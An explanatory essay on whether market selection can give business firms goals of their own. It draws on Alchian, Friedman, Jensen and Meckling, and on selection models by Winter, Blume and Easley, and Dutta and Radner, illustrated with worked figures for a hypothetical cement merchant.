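# Whether market selection gives firms goals of their own

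## What would it mean for a firm to have a goal of its own?

Profitable firms tend to grow, and unprofitable ones tend to shrink or close. Economists call this process market selection. If it goes on long enough, the surviving firms can look as if they pursue profit even when nobody in them intends to. The economist Armen Alchian gave this argument its classic form. In a separate debate, philosophers including Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some companies have beliefs and intentions that are not simply those of their members.

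Whether market selection can give a firm a goal of its own depends on two debates, one in economics about how populations of firms come to behave as they do, and one in philosophy about what something must be like to want anything. Fully explaining how firms came to behave profitably could still leave open whether any of them aims at profit.

### One price rise

An imaginary company sells cement to builders. It pays £8.00 for a bag, sells 100,000 bags a year at £10.00, and spends £150,000 a year on its yard, lorries and wages. Its yearly profit is (10.00 − 8.00) × 100,000 − 150,000, or £50,000. Then the cement works raises its price to £8.40, and the company raises its own to £10.50. A few builders go elsewhere, and sales fall to 98,000 bags. Its profit is now (10.50 − 8.40) × 98,000 − 150,000, or £55,800. If the company had stayed at £10.00 and kept all its customers, it would have made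 £10,000.

A business reporter might write that a company raised its price to protect its profit. The word "to" implies an aim, but the sentence doesn't make clear whether that aim was the owner's, the sales manager's, the company's or nobody's.

Philosophers sort aims and other mental states by how they relate to the world. Morrison and Mota, in *A Theory of Organizational Purpose*, use the philosopher John Searle's classification. A belief is about the world as it is, and it is correct if it matches the world. The sales manager believes, for example, that a bag now costs £8.40. Desires and intentions are about the world as it will be, and the world has to change before it matches them. She wants profit to recover, and she intends to charge £10.50 from Monday. People can have desires that they don't act on or that conflict with each other, but someone who intends to do something has settled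 on doing it.

Philosophers use "agent" for anything that represents how things are, has goals for how they are to be, and acts on both. Economists use the word differently. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) define an agent as a person whom someone else, the principal, engages to perform a service that involves making some decisions. A sales manager is an agent in both senses, since she has a mind and the owner has hired her. The dispute is over whether the company is an agent in the philosophers' sense.

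### Pattern, function and goal

The sales figures can show, at most, that the company's behaviour fits the pursuit of a goal, whatever produced it. One price rise is weak evidence even for that, so suppose the company has raised its price every spring for five years and profit has gone up each time. Suppose also that the price rises because the sales manager thinks a cheap product shames the trade. She would raise it even at a loss, but builders in this town happen not to mind much, so the rises have been profitable. The company's behaviour fits the pursuit of profit, but profit doesn't explain why the rises continue, because she never looks at the accounts and no competitor has yet gone under for failing to raise its price.

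A practice's function is the effect that explains why it has persisted or spread. Suppose the cement company had a different history, and its clerks now follow a routine, a repeated way of doing things that outlasts the people who follow it. They charge a quarter more than the last delivery cost, so a cost of £8.00 a bag gives a price of £10.00, and £8.40 gives £10.50. The founder chose a quarter because he could work it out in his head. Other merchants in the region added a tenth, which brought in only £80,000 on 100,000 bags at 80p a bag. A yard costs £150,000 to run, so they closed. The merchants who added a quarter stayed open and set up branches, where new clerks learned the same sum. The rule is now common because it earned a profit, so earning a profit is its function.

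Biologists call a trait an adaptation if it is present today because of what it did for earlier organisms that had it. The word can be confusing when applied to firms, because people also say that a firm adapts when it notices a change and alters its own conduct. Selection can make a whole trade better suited to its market without any merchant in it changing how they do business.

In this version of the story, the clerks don't know why the figure is a quarter, and no document in the office mentions profit. If a discount warehouse opened next door and the rule became ruinous, they would keep adding a quarter until the company closed. So the function of the practice is to make a profit, even though nothing in the company has profit as its goal.

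A firm's own goal is an end that the firm itself represents and adjusts its conduct to reach, and that is not simply an end of its owners or members. A firm represents an end if something in its workings stands for a state of affairs it has yet to reach, as a written target for next year's profit does. The clerks' rule contains nothing that stands for such a state.

Suppose next that the owner needs money for her daughter's wedding. She studies the accounts, works out how much builders will pay and raises the price to £10.50, ready to reverse the rise if sales collapse. She represents profit as a goal and adjusts her actions to reach it, but the goal is hers, and she is using the company to pursue it. Most talk of what a company wants is probably shorthand for a case like this, and the shorthand is harmless as long as everyone knows what it stands for.

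A case that might meet the whole definition is odder. Morrison and Mota describe a doctor who disagrees with her hospital's policy on birth control but acts at work as if she held the hospital's view. The cement company could have a similar arrangement. Suppose the owner has died and her heirs take no interest in the company. The budget rules set a profit target, and a monthly meeting compares results with it and changes the price when they differ. Everyone at the meeting would privately like to keep the price down for builders they have known for years, but they raise it because the procedure requires it. None of them wants the extra profit for its own sake, yet the company keeps to a target and corrects itself when it drifts. A sceptic will reply that the target is just words that the owner wrote and others read, and that the people at the meeting follow the procedure because they want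 their salaries. The hardest question in the subject is how much this reply can explain away.

A company can also have a goal without showing the matching pattern of behaviour. On the most generous reading of "goal", it can have profit as its goal and still lose money every year. A pricing method that a new company adopted last week may serve the company's goal without having a function yet, since nothing has had time to persist or spread because of it.

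Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Prices and profits are evidence about the pattern. The history of a practice, and of the firms that lacked it, is evidence about its function. To support the claim that a firm has a goal, one has to find a representation of the end inside the firm and see whether the firm's conduct changes when it can no longer reach that end. Market selection acts through the effects of practices, so it readily explains their functions, but it is much less obvious that it can produce a representation of profit in a firm that had none.

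### The view that only people have goals

Many readers will think the matter is simpler than this, because companies are made of people and only people want things. In *Organizational decision making*, Kleindorfer and Kunreuther (2012) write that "organizations do not make decisions, people do", introducing the claim with "after all" as something everyone accepts, before taking a different view. Two classic works in the theory of the firm argue for the common opinion.

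In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March propose treating the firm as a coalition. The economist Robert Gibbons, a former student of March, quotes the book's best-known sentence from the 1992 edition: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." Gibbons explains the reasoning in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (2019). The members of a firm want different things, and their disagreements stay unresolved for years, so a theory of how firms decide will fail if it insists that the firm's aims are consistent. Cyert and March see the executive as a kind of political broker who has to hold the coalition together.

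Side payments hold it together. Some are in money, but many are promises about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to build up strategy and organisations instead of finance and accounting. In the cement company, the sales manager wants volume, the foreman wants steady hours and the bank wants its interest. The sales manager might accept £10.50 a bag in return for a promise that the company will go on delivering small orders. The price is then whatever they had reached when the argument stopped, and the promise about small orders will limit what they can agree next time.

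This reasoning works against the assumption that a firm sets out with one consistent aim, but it is weaker as a proof that a firm can never come to have an aim. Cyert and March call the bargaining over side payments "the central process of goal specification", so on their own account the coalition ends up with something that functions as a goal, at least for a while. Inconsistency alone doesn't rule out goals either, since a person who wants both to save money and to move house still has them. But anyone who says that the cement company wants profit still has to show where among the bargains that want is found.

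Gibbons thinks that organisations can be both less and more rational than their members. In his account, March leads one to ask why they are less rational, while Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human reasoning leads one to ask why they are more so. If Gibbons is right, nobody can infer a firm's conduct from the reasoning of any one member, but that fits a firm with no goal just as well as a firm with its own.

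Jensen and Meckling write that what economists called the theory of the firm was really a theory of markets, in which the firm was a "black box" that somehow maximised profit. Nobody had explained how people with conflicting objectives produced that result. Their own explanation assumes that individuals maximise, but does not assume that firms do. They call a company a legal fiction, meaning a construct that lets the law treat an organisation as an individual, and say it serves as a nexus for contracts among workers, lenders, suppliers, customers and owners. "The firm is not an individual," they write, and asking what its objective should be is "seriously misleading". They think a firm behaves like a market. People seldom think of the wheat market as a person with intentions, and in their view it is the same error to think of a company that way.

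Suppose the founder of the cement company sells nine tenths of his shares and stays on as manager. He would like to hold the price at £10.00 for the builders he drinks with, which on the figures above costs the company £45,800 a year. As sole owner he would have borne all of that, but with a tenth of the shares he bears £4,580, and the friendships may be worth that to him. The other shareholders can pay to monitor him, and he can spend money to bind himself to good conduct. Jensen and Meckling call the loss that still remains the residual loss, and the three amounts together agency costs. The resulting price suits the various parties well enough, given their contracts, but it need not be the most profitable one. Nobody is aiming to maximise profit any longer, and the company may not even behave as if someone were.

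Morrison and Mota list Jensen and Meckling's article among theories that give the firm an intention to make profits, but the text contradicts this. Jensen and Meckling set out to explain, among other things, why a manager who has sold part of the equity will choose activities that make the firm worth less than if he owned all of it.

Jensen and Meckling offer the legal-fiction view as a definition, and they concede that it has little substantive content. They use it to direct attention to why particular contracts arise and what happens when they change. As an argument that firms have no goals, it rests mostly on comparing firms to markets, and other writers have distinguished the two on this very point. According to the review article *Microfoundations of Organizational Goals*, Friedrich Hayek distinguished designed orders, such as organisations, from spontaneous ones, such as markets, mainly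 by whether the order pursues a specific goal. A firm can have a budget and hold monthly meetings to work out why it missed a target and what to do about it, but the wheat market has no budget and no such meetings. Jensen and Meckling could answer that the meeting is just more people, each keeping to a contract for his own reasons. That correctly describes who is in the meeting, but it does less to explain why the people there keep working towards the same target after all the original members have been replaced.

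Morrison and Mota argue from staff turnover that an organisation can have what they call a corporate mind, a lasting set of beliefs and intentions of its own. Their example is an airport that takes forty years to build. Investors and cement suppliers will not rely on one person's intention to finish it, because that person may retire, die or prove unable to do it. An organisation can hold the intention for that long in its policies, manuals and staff habits. Morrison and Mota are describing an ideal type, and they accept that many organisations fall short of it. They also hold that an organisation's beliefs and intentions derive from human minds, just as a book is about something only because people interpret the marks on its pages. So even on this friendlier account, a company's goal can outlast any one of its people but still depends on human minds.

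The question is harder for an AI-run firm, a company in which AI agents make the operating decisions, whether or not it has human owners. The people whose goals would explain the firm may be absent, and then nobody could settle the matter of the £10.50 by pointing to what an owner wanted or a bargain a manager had made.

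## How can a market produce profit-seeking that nobody intends?

The £10.50 price may have an explanation even if nobody's wishes explain it. Alchian offered one in his 1950 paper *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He first works out what an economist could predict about firms whose owners have no aims or foresight, and then adds the aims back.

Alchian was joining a dispute about how businessmen set prices. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch had reported that businessmen based prices on the full cost of the product. According to the textbooks, they should have used marginal analysis, which means expanding until the last unit sold adds as much to costs as to revenue. Richard Lester concluded that the textbooks were wrong, and Fritz Machlup answered that businessmen do think in marginal terms. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) reports that Alchian told a conference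 decades later that both positions were irrelevant. Levallois thinks that Alchian's own doubts grew out of his work at the RAND Corporation, a research body funded by the US Air Force. Aircraft makers had a formula for the labour that each successive plane would take. Alchian tested it on runs of a thousand planes and found an average error of 25%.

### Why nobody can follow the instruction to maximise profit

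Suppose the owner of the cement company is deciding whether to stock a new quick-setting cement. She thinks that if she stocks it, she is equally likely to end the year with a profit of £120,000 or a loss of £20,000. Without it, she would make between £30,000 and £50,000. The average is £50,000 with the new cement and £40,000 without it. Alchian, following the economist Gerhard Tintner, calls it nonsensical to ask which choice maximises profit, because each has a spread of possible outcomes and the spreads overlap. At the end of the year an all-knowing observer could say which choice would have made more money, but the owner has to decide in January.

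If she goes by the averages, she ignores an even chance of a loss that might close the yard. She could sensibly pick the spread of outcomes she prefers, but then she is choosing by her taste for risk. Alchian keeps "maximum profits" as a description, in hindsight, of the best result that was available. He rejects "profit maximization" as a rule for choosing in advance, except in a world of certainty.

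She can still want as much money as she can get. But that desire doesn't determine her action, so an economist who knows about it can't predict what she will do.

### Survival without foresight

Alchian looks at results instead. To survive market selection, a firm needs a profit, but not the largest possible one. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," he writes. Among the cement merchants, adding a third to costs might have been more profitable than adding a quarter, but the market could not have selected that rule if no merchant in the region ever tried it.

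To find out how much survival can do by itself, Alchian imagines a case where only chance is at work. Thousands of travellers set out from Chicago, each on a road picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might call them far-sighted. If somebody then moves the petrol to another road, the travellers who had run out there start moving again, so the traffic shifts to that road even though no traveller has switched roads.

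Long survival isn't proof of skill either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level. Alchian writes that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and that if the players' heirs continued the games, about a dozen would still be going after a thousand years. The standard formula gives closer to eighty and eight. So a company's survival for a hundred years isn't evidence of good judgement until one knows how many companies started out with it and what risks they ran.

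Yet an economist can predict much about a population like this. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman who answers a survey says he hasn't changed the size of his workforce. They may all be telling the truth. Firms that happened to use less labour per pound of capital now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive and they grow faster. The industry ends up using less labour per pound of capital, as the textbook predicts, even though no firm has adjusted its own ratio.

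Alchian concludes that "individual motivation and foresight, while sufficient, are not necessary". They are not necessary because the economist's prediction requires only knowledge of what it takes to survive and a group of firms that differ from one another. On Alchian's own account of uncertainty, motivation would be sufficient only with a good deal of foresight, since wanting profit doesn't reveal which action will earn it. He adds straight away that he isn't claiming that motivation is absent.

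The economist Edith Penrose objected to comparing firms with living things, and Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory didn't depend on the comparison. Levallois partly agrees, because he finds that the theory has a second, underlying comparison, with the physics of gases. A gas has a steady pressure although its molecules move erratically, and Alchian remarks that atoms don't know the laws of nature. Similarly, an industry can have regular properties that none of its firms is trying to produce.

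### Copying and trying things out

Chance was only the extreme case. In the second half of the article, Alchian reintroduces purposeful behavior, which supplies much of the variety that selection acts on.

People who don't know what to do copy whoever seems to be succeeding. Alchian explains conventional mark-ups this way, along with the habit of following a rival's prices and the "orthodox" ratios that accountants recommend. He regards them as imitations of past success that became rules. A new merchant who marks up his goods by a quarter because a prosperous yard across town does so is trying to make money, even if his clerks never learn the reason. Copying also spares people the blame they would get if a decision of their own went wrong. An imitator who gets a rule slightly wrong may find a better one by accident. In Alchian's scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation,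 and positive profit to natural selection.

The other source is trial and error. Alchian doubts that it leads a firm to the best position, and compares the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of the rock it is on, but to reach the top of the mound it might first have to go down. If conditions keep changing, a firm can't even be sure that its last move was an improvement, because it has nothing comparable to judge the result by. "Trial and error becomes survival or death," he writes. The market may then select the method that works, even though none of the firms has found out which one it is.

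### From surviving to behaving "as if"

Stephen Enke, a university colleague, had urged Alchian to write the article when Alchian thought the point too obvious to publish. Enke (1951) made a stronger version of the argument in *On maximizing profits*. If competition is intense and lasts long enough, the surviving firms will be those that have come close to their most profitable position, by luck or by skill. Economists can then predict the industry's behavior as if every firm knew how to maximize its profits.

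Alchian had been more careful, warning that the economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in expecting actions to converge on what perfect foresight would have chosen, because selection can work only on what somebody has tried. Levallois takes him to mean that industries come to consist only of maximising firms, which fits Enke's position better than Alchian's words. Sidney Winter later attacked this stronger claim, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley examined it in their theorems.

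Milton Friedman had refereed Alchian's article for the journal that published it, and he used the survival argument in his 1953 essay on method, "The Methodology of Positive Economics". A later collection of papers about the essay, also titled *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, ranks it as the most cited and most controversial writing on method in twentieth-century economics. Friedman hypothesised that, in a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they were trying to maximise their expected returns and had all the information they needed to succeed. Economists can use this as-if explanation to predict what firms do without claiming that firms try to maximise returns.

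Friedman knew that businessmen don't solve the equations for maximizing profit. An expert billiard player doesn't solve equations either, but one can predict his shots well by supposing that he knows the geometry and calculates every angle in an instant. If his shots weren't about as good as those calculations would make them, he wouldn't be an expert. Friedman also describes the leaves of a tree, which are arranged as if each leaf were seeking as much sunlight as it could get.

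Friedman's comparisons of firms to a billiard player and to leaves differ in a way that his purpose allowed him to ignore. The player really does want to pot the ball and only his geometrical calculations are make-believe, whereas with the leaves the wanting is make-believe too. Since the same reasoning covers both, it can't be used to decide whether a company is more like the player or the leaf.

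Friedman's use of natural selection also leaves open whether managers seek profit. He writes that the immediate cause of a firm's decisions can be habit, chance or anything else. If the decisions happen to match those of a well-informed maximiser, the firm will gain resources and expand. Otherwise it will tend to lose resources, and only money from outside can keep it going. One possible cause is a manager who studies the accounts every night because he wants every penny. If Friedman's hypothesis predicts well, it predicts equally well for that manager and for clerks who add a quarter without knowing why.

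Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, are right that economists can often model firms as profit maximisers even if maximising was not, and could not have been, the firms' goal. They also argue that a firm's existence is some evidence that it is more efficient than the firms that failed, and so gives regulators some reason to leave its practices alone. Borel's coin-tossers are a good reason for caution about this second claim, because some firms will survive for a long time even if nothing they did was better than what the others did.

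### Three merchants who never change their rules

Three hypothetical builders' merchants each have £1 million of capital. The first sells only for cash and earns 2% a year on its capital. The second gives builders a month to pay and earns 5%. The third gives them six months and earns 10%, because this attracts many builders and, in good times, they eventually pay. All three reinvest everything they earn, and none ever changes its credit terms.

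After 30 years the six-month merchant has £17.4 million, about 74% of the capital in the trade. The average return in the trade, weighted by capital, has risen from 5.7% at the start to about 8.5%. Each merchant still earns the same rate of return as in the first year, so the rise doesn't mean that merchants have learned to use their capital better.

The average return rises because capital accumulates where returns are high. Let m be the average return and V the variance of the returns, a measure of how widely they are spread, both weighted by capital. A merchant with a share s of the capital and a return r will have a share of s(1 + r)/(1 + m) next year. Multiplying each new share by its return and adding the results gives the new average, which is higher than the old one by V/(1 + m). In the first year V is 0.00109, so the average rises by about a tenth of a percentage point. If the merchants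 all earned the same return, V would be zero and the average would not change, however hard they competed. Levallois points out that the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose methods Alchian learned as a student, had described natural selection in these terms. Natural selection uses up the differences between individuals and stops when none are left.

Then the building trade slumps and builders start to default. The merchant that gave them six months to pay earns 2%, while the cash-only merchant, which has no bad debts, earns 10%.

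| Merchant | Return, years 1–30 | Capital after 30 years (share) | Return, years 31–60 | Capital after 60 years (share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | 2% | £1.8m (7.7%) | 10% | £31.6m (38.6%) |
| One month to pay | 5% | £4.3m (18.3%) | 5% | £18.7m (22.8%) |
| Six months to pay | 10% | £17.4m (74.0%) | 2% | £31.6m (38.6%) |

The average return drops at once from 8.5% to 3.2%, because nearly three quarters of the capital is now held under the wrong credit rule. The cash-only merchant takes another 30 years to draw level with the six-month merchant, and the average takes about 56 years to return to 8.5%. This recovery is possible only because the cash-only merchant had stayed open through three decades of poor returns. If it had closed, no merchant would have been left using the cash-only rule.

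The six-month merchant could do much better if it compared its returns with its rivals' every December. After one bad year, it would see that it had earned 2% while they had earned 10%, and it would start asking for cash. If switching were free and the new rule raised its return at once, it would have about £282 million after the second 30 years, almost nine times what it would have if it never changed.

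Alchian's doubts about trial and error apply here too, because tracking helps a merchant only when conditions last long enough for the information to be useful. The tracking merchant gains so much because the returns swap only once. If they swapped every year, a merchant that always adopted last year's best rule would always be a year late and earn 2% a year, while one that stuck to either extreme would average about 5.9%.

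When merchants follow fixed rules, only the population as a whole adapts to the slump. To track its returns, a merchant needs a record of what it earned, something to compare the record with, and some way for the comparison to change what its clerks do. Merchants with fixed rules need none of these, and an outside observer would see the same 74% share whether or not merchants tracked their returns.

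### Traders who bid at random

Market selection takes years and requires some firms to fail. Gode and Sunder (1993) studied what a market can do with aimless participants in a single trading session, where nobody goes out of business. They ran a type of experiment that economists had often run with people, but replaced the people with simple programs they called "zero-intelligence" traders.

The market was a double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices whenever they like, and a sale takes place when the two meet. Each seller has a cost, and each buyer has a value, which is what the good is worth to that buyer. The programs picked their prices at random, within limits that Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint. A buyer's bid had to fall between zero and its value, and a seller's asking price between its cost and some upper limit. The programs had no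 memory and did not learn. Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtain.

Suppose three buyers value a bag of cement at £10, £8 and £5, and three sellers have costs of £4, £6 and £12. The group gains the most, £8, when the £10 and £8 buyers trade with the £4 and £6 sellers. If the £12 seller also sells to the £5 buyer, the total gain falls by £7. The constraint against trading at a loss rules out such a sale. It also makes the right traders more likely to trade, because a buyer who can bid anything up to £10 will make the highest bid more often than one who must stop at £5. With the constraint in place, Gode and Sunder found that traders captured close to 100% of the possible gains. They concluded that this efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction and owed little to the traders' motives, intelligence or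 learning.

Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. Real markets stop people from spending money they don't have, but no market stops a buyer from bringing more money than the good is worth to her, and the organisers couldn't know that value anyway. So the constraint that Gode and Sunder counted as part of the market is a rule about traders' behaviour, that they never trade at a loss. Random traders without that rule did not reach efficient results, so the comparison shows that the rule matters.

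Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute Gode and Sunder's claim that prices settled down. They put the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period at 8.53 for the random programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that used past bids to estimate which prices the other side would accept. So steady prices require some learning, though not much.

Efficiency also depends on the details of the auction. In Gode and Sunder's version, traders draw new random prices after every sale, which researchers call resampling. According to *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, the no-loss rule is no longer enough for efficiency when old bids and asking prices stay in force, and learning then improves the result sharply. Sunder's *The importance of structural rationality* (2023) is more cautious than the 1993 paper, and holds that some important market outcomes depend on how intelligent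 the traders are and others do not.

With these corrections, the experiment still supports a good part of what Alchian claimed. Traders can realise most of the gains from trade without anyone trying to, provided the rules of trading are right and nobody deals at a loss. But Gode and Sunder wrote the no-loss rule into the programs, and no trader grew or went under, so the experiment is no evidence that selection could have produced the rule. Gjerstad and Shachat argue that traders who accept only deals that leave them better off are seeking profit after all. That seems too generous, because a program that values a bag at £10 will pay £9.99 for it as readily as £4.00, while a buyer who wanted to make money would prefer the lower price.

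## Does market selection favour firms that maximise profit?

Market selection could produce the no-loss rule that Gode and Sunder gave their random traders only if firms that trade at a loss disappeared. Enke's and Friedman's arguments require a stronger condition, that every rule except the most profitable one disappears. Economists have since worked out when this happens, and their results limit which goals anyone could attribute to a firm based on its history. A market might favour the firms that earn most, grow fastest or are least likely to fail, and these can be different firms.

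### Habits, growth and time

In his Yale thesis, finished in 1964, Sidney Winter tested Friedman's argument with simple formal models of an industry. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalls finding that the conclusion depended on assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned.

Market selection can spread a habit only if the firms that grew because of it keep it after growing. Suppose merchants draw their credit terms by lot every January, and one set of terms earns 10% while the other earns 2%. The merchants who drew the good terms last year now have more capital, but they are no more likely than anyone else to draw them again, so the average return in the trade will stay around 6% however long the merchants compete.

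More profitable firms also have to grow faster for selection to favour them. The merchant that gave builders six months to pay came to hold 74% of the trade's capital because all three merchants reinvested everything they earned. If its owner had taken nine tenths of the earnings out of the business, its capital would have grown by 1% a year, to £1.35 million after 30 years. The cash-only merchant, reinvesting everything at a fifth of the return, would have had £1.8 million.

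Selection also takes time. If two rules start with equal capital and earn 6% and 5% a year, the better rule takes about 230 years to reach a 90% share. Few business conditions last that long. The review article *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) describes simulations by Carroll and Harrison, calibrated to empirical studies, in which competing organisations took a very long time to approach a steady state. Weaker strategies often survived permanently if they had gained an early foothold.

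In his 1964 work, Winter looked for faults in the argument but also, according to Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994), tried to identify the circumstances in which selection could favour maximisers. Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, described one such case, a competitive industry of firms that satisfice, meaning they keep a way of working as long as its results are good enough. The "remnant" is the few firms that go on trying new things. Without them, the industry could settle on a rule that is merely adequate.

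### Routines that change other routines

Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, turned these ideas into computer models. Each firm has some capital and a set of routines that determine what it produces and how. It keeps its routines while its profit is good enough. Otherwise it searches, either by trying techniques close to its own or by copying a rival, and it switches if the new technique would be cheaper at current wages and prices. Profitable firms then buy more capital, and firms that make losses shrink. The state of the industry next year depends only on its state this year and on chance, which makes the model a Markov process. Nelson and Winter used simulations of this kind to study rising wages, economic growth and competition through innovation.

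In such a model, a cement merchant would have one routine for setting its price and another for deciding when to reconsider that routine. The second routine needs a profit figure to compare with a standard, and the clerks who always added a quarter had no such figure. But nobody in the firm has to work out the best price, and the search stops once profit is acceptable.

In one version of the model, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. According to Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, these assumptions are why that version supports the as-if hypothesis. The same type of firm is always the fittest, and it comes to dominate the market through its retained earnings. Nelson and Winter themselves warned that a change in market conditions can change which rule is most profitable. Firms change those conditions as they grow, because they sell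 more and prices fall.

### What Blume and Easley proved

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, let prices respond. In their main model, each firm has one owner, production takes one period, and nobody can lend or borrow. A firm can buy inputs only with the revenue its owner reinvests from the last period. A profit-maximising firm uses that money to produce the output that will sell for the most, and other firms spend it less well. Owners foresee prices correctly and choose how much to reinvest.

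Survival then depends on the firm's rate of return and its owner's discount factor, which measures patience. An owner with a factor of 0.95 values a pound next year at 95p today. Multiplying the two numbers gives each firm a score for the year, and dividing firm A's score by firm B's gives a yearly ratio. If the running product of these ratios shrinks towards zero, firm A ends up with none of the economy's capital.

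A maximiser will drive out a firm with the same technology and an equally patient owner, provided that the other firm never does better and falls short by at least some fixed percentage again and again. The result also requires that the other firm's returns don't increase as it grows. The firms can be in different industries, but a maximiser can't drive out the only maker of something people need, however badly its owner runs it, because the price of its product would rise without limit as its output shrank.

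The condition about patience matters a great deal. Suppose one owner reinvests 90% of her revenue and gets back £1.12 for each pound, so her capital grows by 0.8% a year. Another reinvests 96% and gets back only £1.08, but his capital grows by 3.7% a year. If they start with equal capital and their returns don't change, the first owner will have less than 6% of their combined capital after a century, even though her firm earns the higher return. Market selection favours the firms that grow fastest, and these are reliably the most profitable only when owners reinvest the same share of revenue.

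### Why prices may never settle

Even when only profit maximisers survive, the market may not behave as textbooks describe. Blume and Easley show this with two firms that both maximise profit. Suppose one makes cement, the other makes bricks, and builders need both. For one choice of builders' demand, the economy is in balance when the cement firm has about 53% of the capital. If it starts with 60%, it makes too much cement, the price collapses and it loses money. Under their equations, its share falls to 40% in the next period, then goes to 81%, 33% and 91%.

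The swings die out if builders can easily substitute one product for the other. They persist if a 1% change in the relative price shifts the proportions that builders buy by less than about 0.4%. As builders become even less flexible, the cycles grow longer and finally become chaotic. The as-if hypothesis is true of both firms throughout, but while the swings persist, the market never reaches the textbook equilibrium of steady output and zero profits.

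Adding two wasteful firms makes the outcome worse. Each makes both cement and bricks, but the two efficient firms could together make more of both from the same inputs. If demand is inflexible enough, only the wasteful firms survive, perhaps because a firm that makes both products is less exposed when the price of one collapses. Blume and Easley also simulate an economy that starts with only the wasteful firms, then add an entrepreneur who has the efficient cement technology. She loses everything, even if she starts with a third of the capital. A merger of the two efficient firms would reverse the outcome, because a single owner would move money between cement and bricks.

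Friedman accepted that outside money could keep a poorly performing firm going. If every investor foresees returns correctly, nobody funds a wasteful firm, so there are none for selection to remove. If some investors are wrong, the wasteful firms they back last as long as those investors have money, and Blume and Easley show that they needn't lose it. In one example, a mistaken investor puts an eighth of his savings into a wasteful firm every period, while his rival forecasts the prices that would hold if she owned all the wealth. She ends up with all of it only if she starts with more than 99.94%.

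An investor who could forecast correctly regardless of what the others did would do better, but Blume and Easley think that assuming such a person exists takes for granted what needs to be shown. They agree with the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who argued in 1957 that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, economists should include selection itself in their theories.

### Firms that maximise profit and are certain to fail

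Blume and Easley's model has no randomness. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, study firms whose earnings vary randomly around an average, and reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

In Dutta and Radner's model, an entrepreneur decides how much of the firm's accumulated cash to pay out, and the firm closes when the cash runs out. The firm's profit is the expected total of its payouts, with later ones discounted. Cash kept in the firm protects it against a run of losses, but investors have to do without that money. Dutta and Radner prove that the most profitable policy is to keep all cash up to a fixed ceiling and pay out the rest. The firm's reserve therefore never exceeds the ceiling, and given unlimited time, a run of losses is certain to wipe it out.

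Suppose the cement company earns £50,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of £100,000, and its investors discount the future at 10% a year. Dutta and Radner's formulas give a ceiling of about £287,000. A company that starts with that much cash is worth £500,000 to its investors and lasts between 27 and 28 years on average. If the manager instead pays out a steady £40,000 a year and the company keeps the rest, it is worth only about £319,000 but has a 44% chance of never closing.

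The investors would still expect to get back more than the £287,000 they put in, so the cautious manager might well find backers. Dutta and Radner argue more generally that the going rate of return is usually lower than the best businesses could pay, so someone with a very good business can offer investors that rate and still have room to pursue something other than profit.

If one company of each type opened every year, the number of maximisers would level off at 27 or 28, because they would then close as fast as they opened. The number of cautious companies would keep growing, by at least 44 a century. In the long run, practically all surviving firms would be ones that had not maximised profit.

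Dutta and Radner claim to have found "the exact opposite" of the market selection argument, but their result has limits. It concerns the number of firms, and they mention a related model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive come to dominate in number while the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. Their model also leaves out takeovers, and a raider might buy a company that held a lot of cash. They think whether takeovers would change their results much depends on what a takeover costs. The effect is also slow. In the cement example, the cautious companies would need more than half a century to outnumber the others by the surest estimate, and economies change a great deal in that time.

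Part of the dispute is about the word "profit", which Nelson and Winter use to mean earnings and Dutta and Radner use to mean what investors receive. Dutta and Radner accept that if firms rationally maximised earnings, the market in Nelson and Winter's model would select them.

### Crowded markets and small ones

Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, obtains something like Friedman's result from firms that pick their output at random and never change it. One new firm enters in each period, whether or not entry is profitable, and closes when its accumulated profits turn negative. If each firm is tiny compared with the market and entry costs are low enough, the firms that survive after a long time will almost certainly be producing at or very near their most profitable output. The survivors will also have the best combination of costs and demand, so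 some firms that happened to maximise profit will have failed because their costs and demand were less favourable.

Each new firm lowers the price that the others can charge, until even the best-placed firm at its best output barely breaks even. The highest possible profit is then about zero, so a firm that doesn't maximise profit makes a loss and can't survive. But firms in Luo's model have no bad years once they have settled in, and firms in Dutta and Radner's model don't compete for customers. These differences largely explain why the two models disagree. Dutta and Radner report that, in their preliminary work on competition for customers, maximisers are guaranteed neither to prevail nor to fail.

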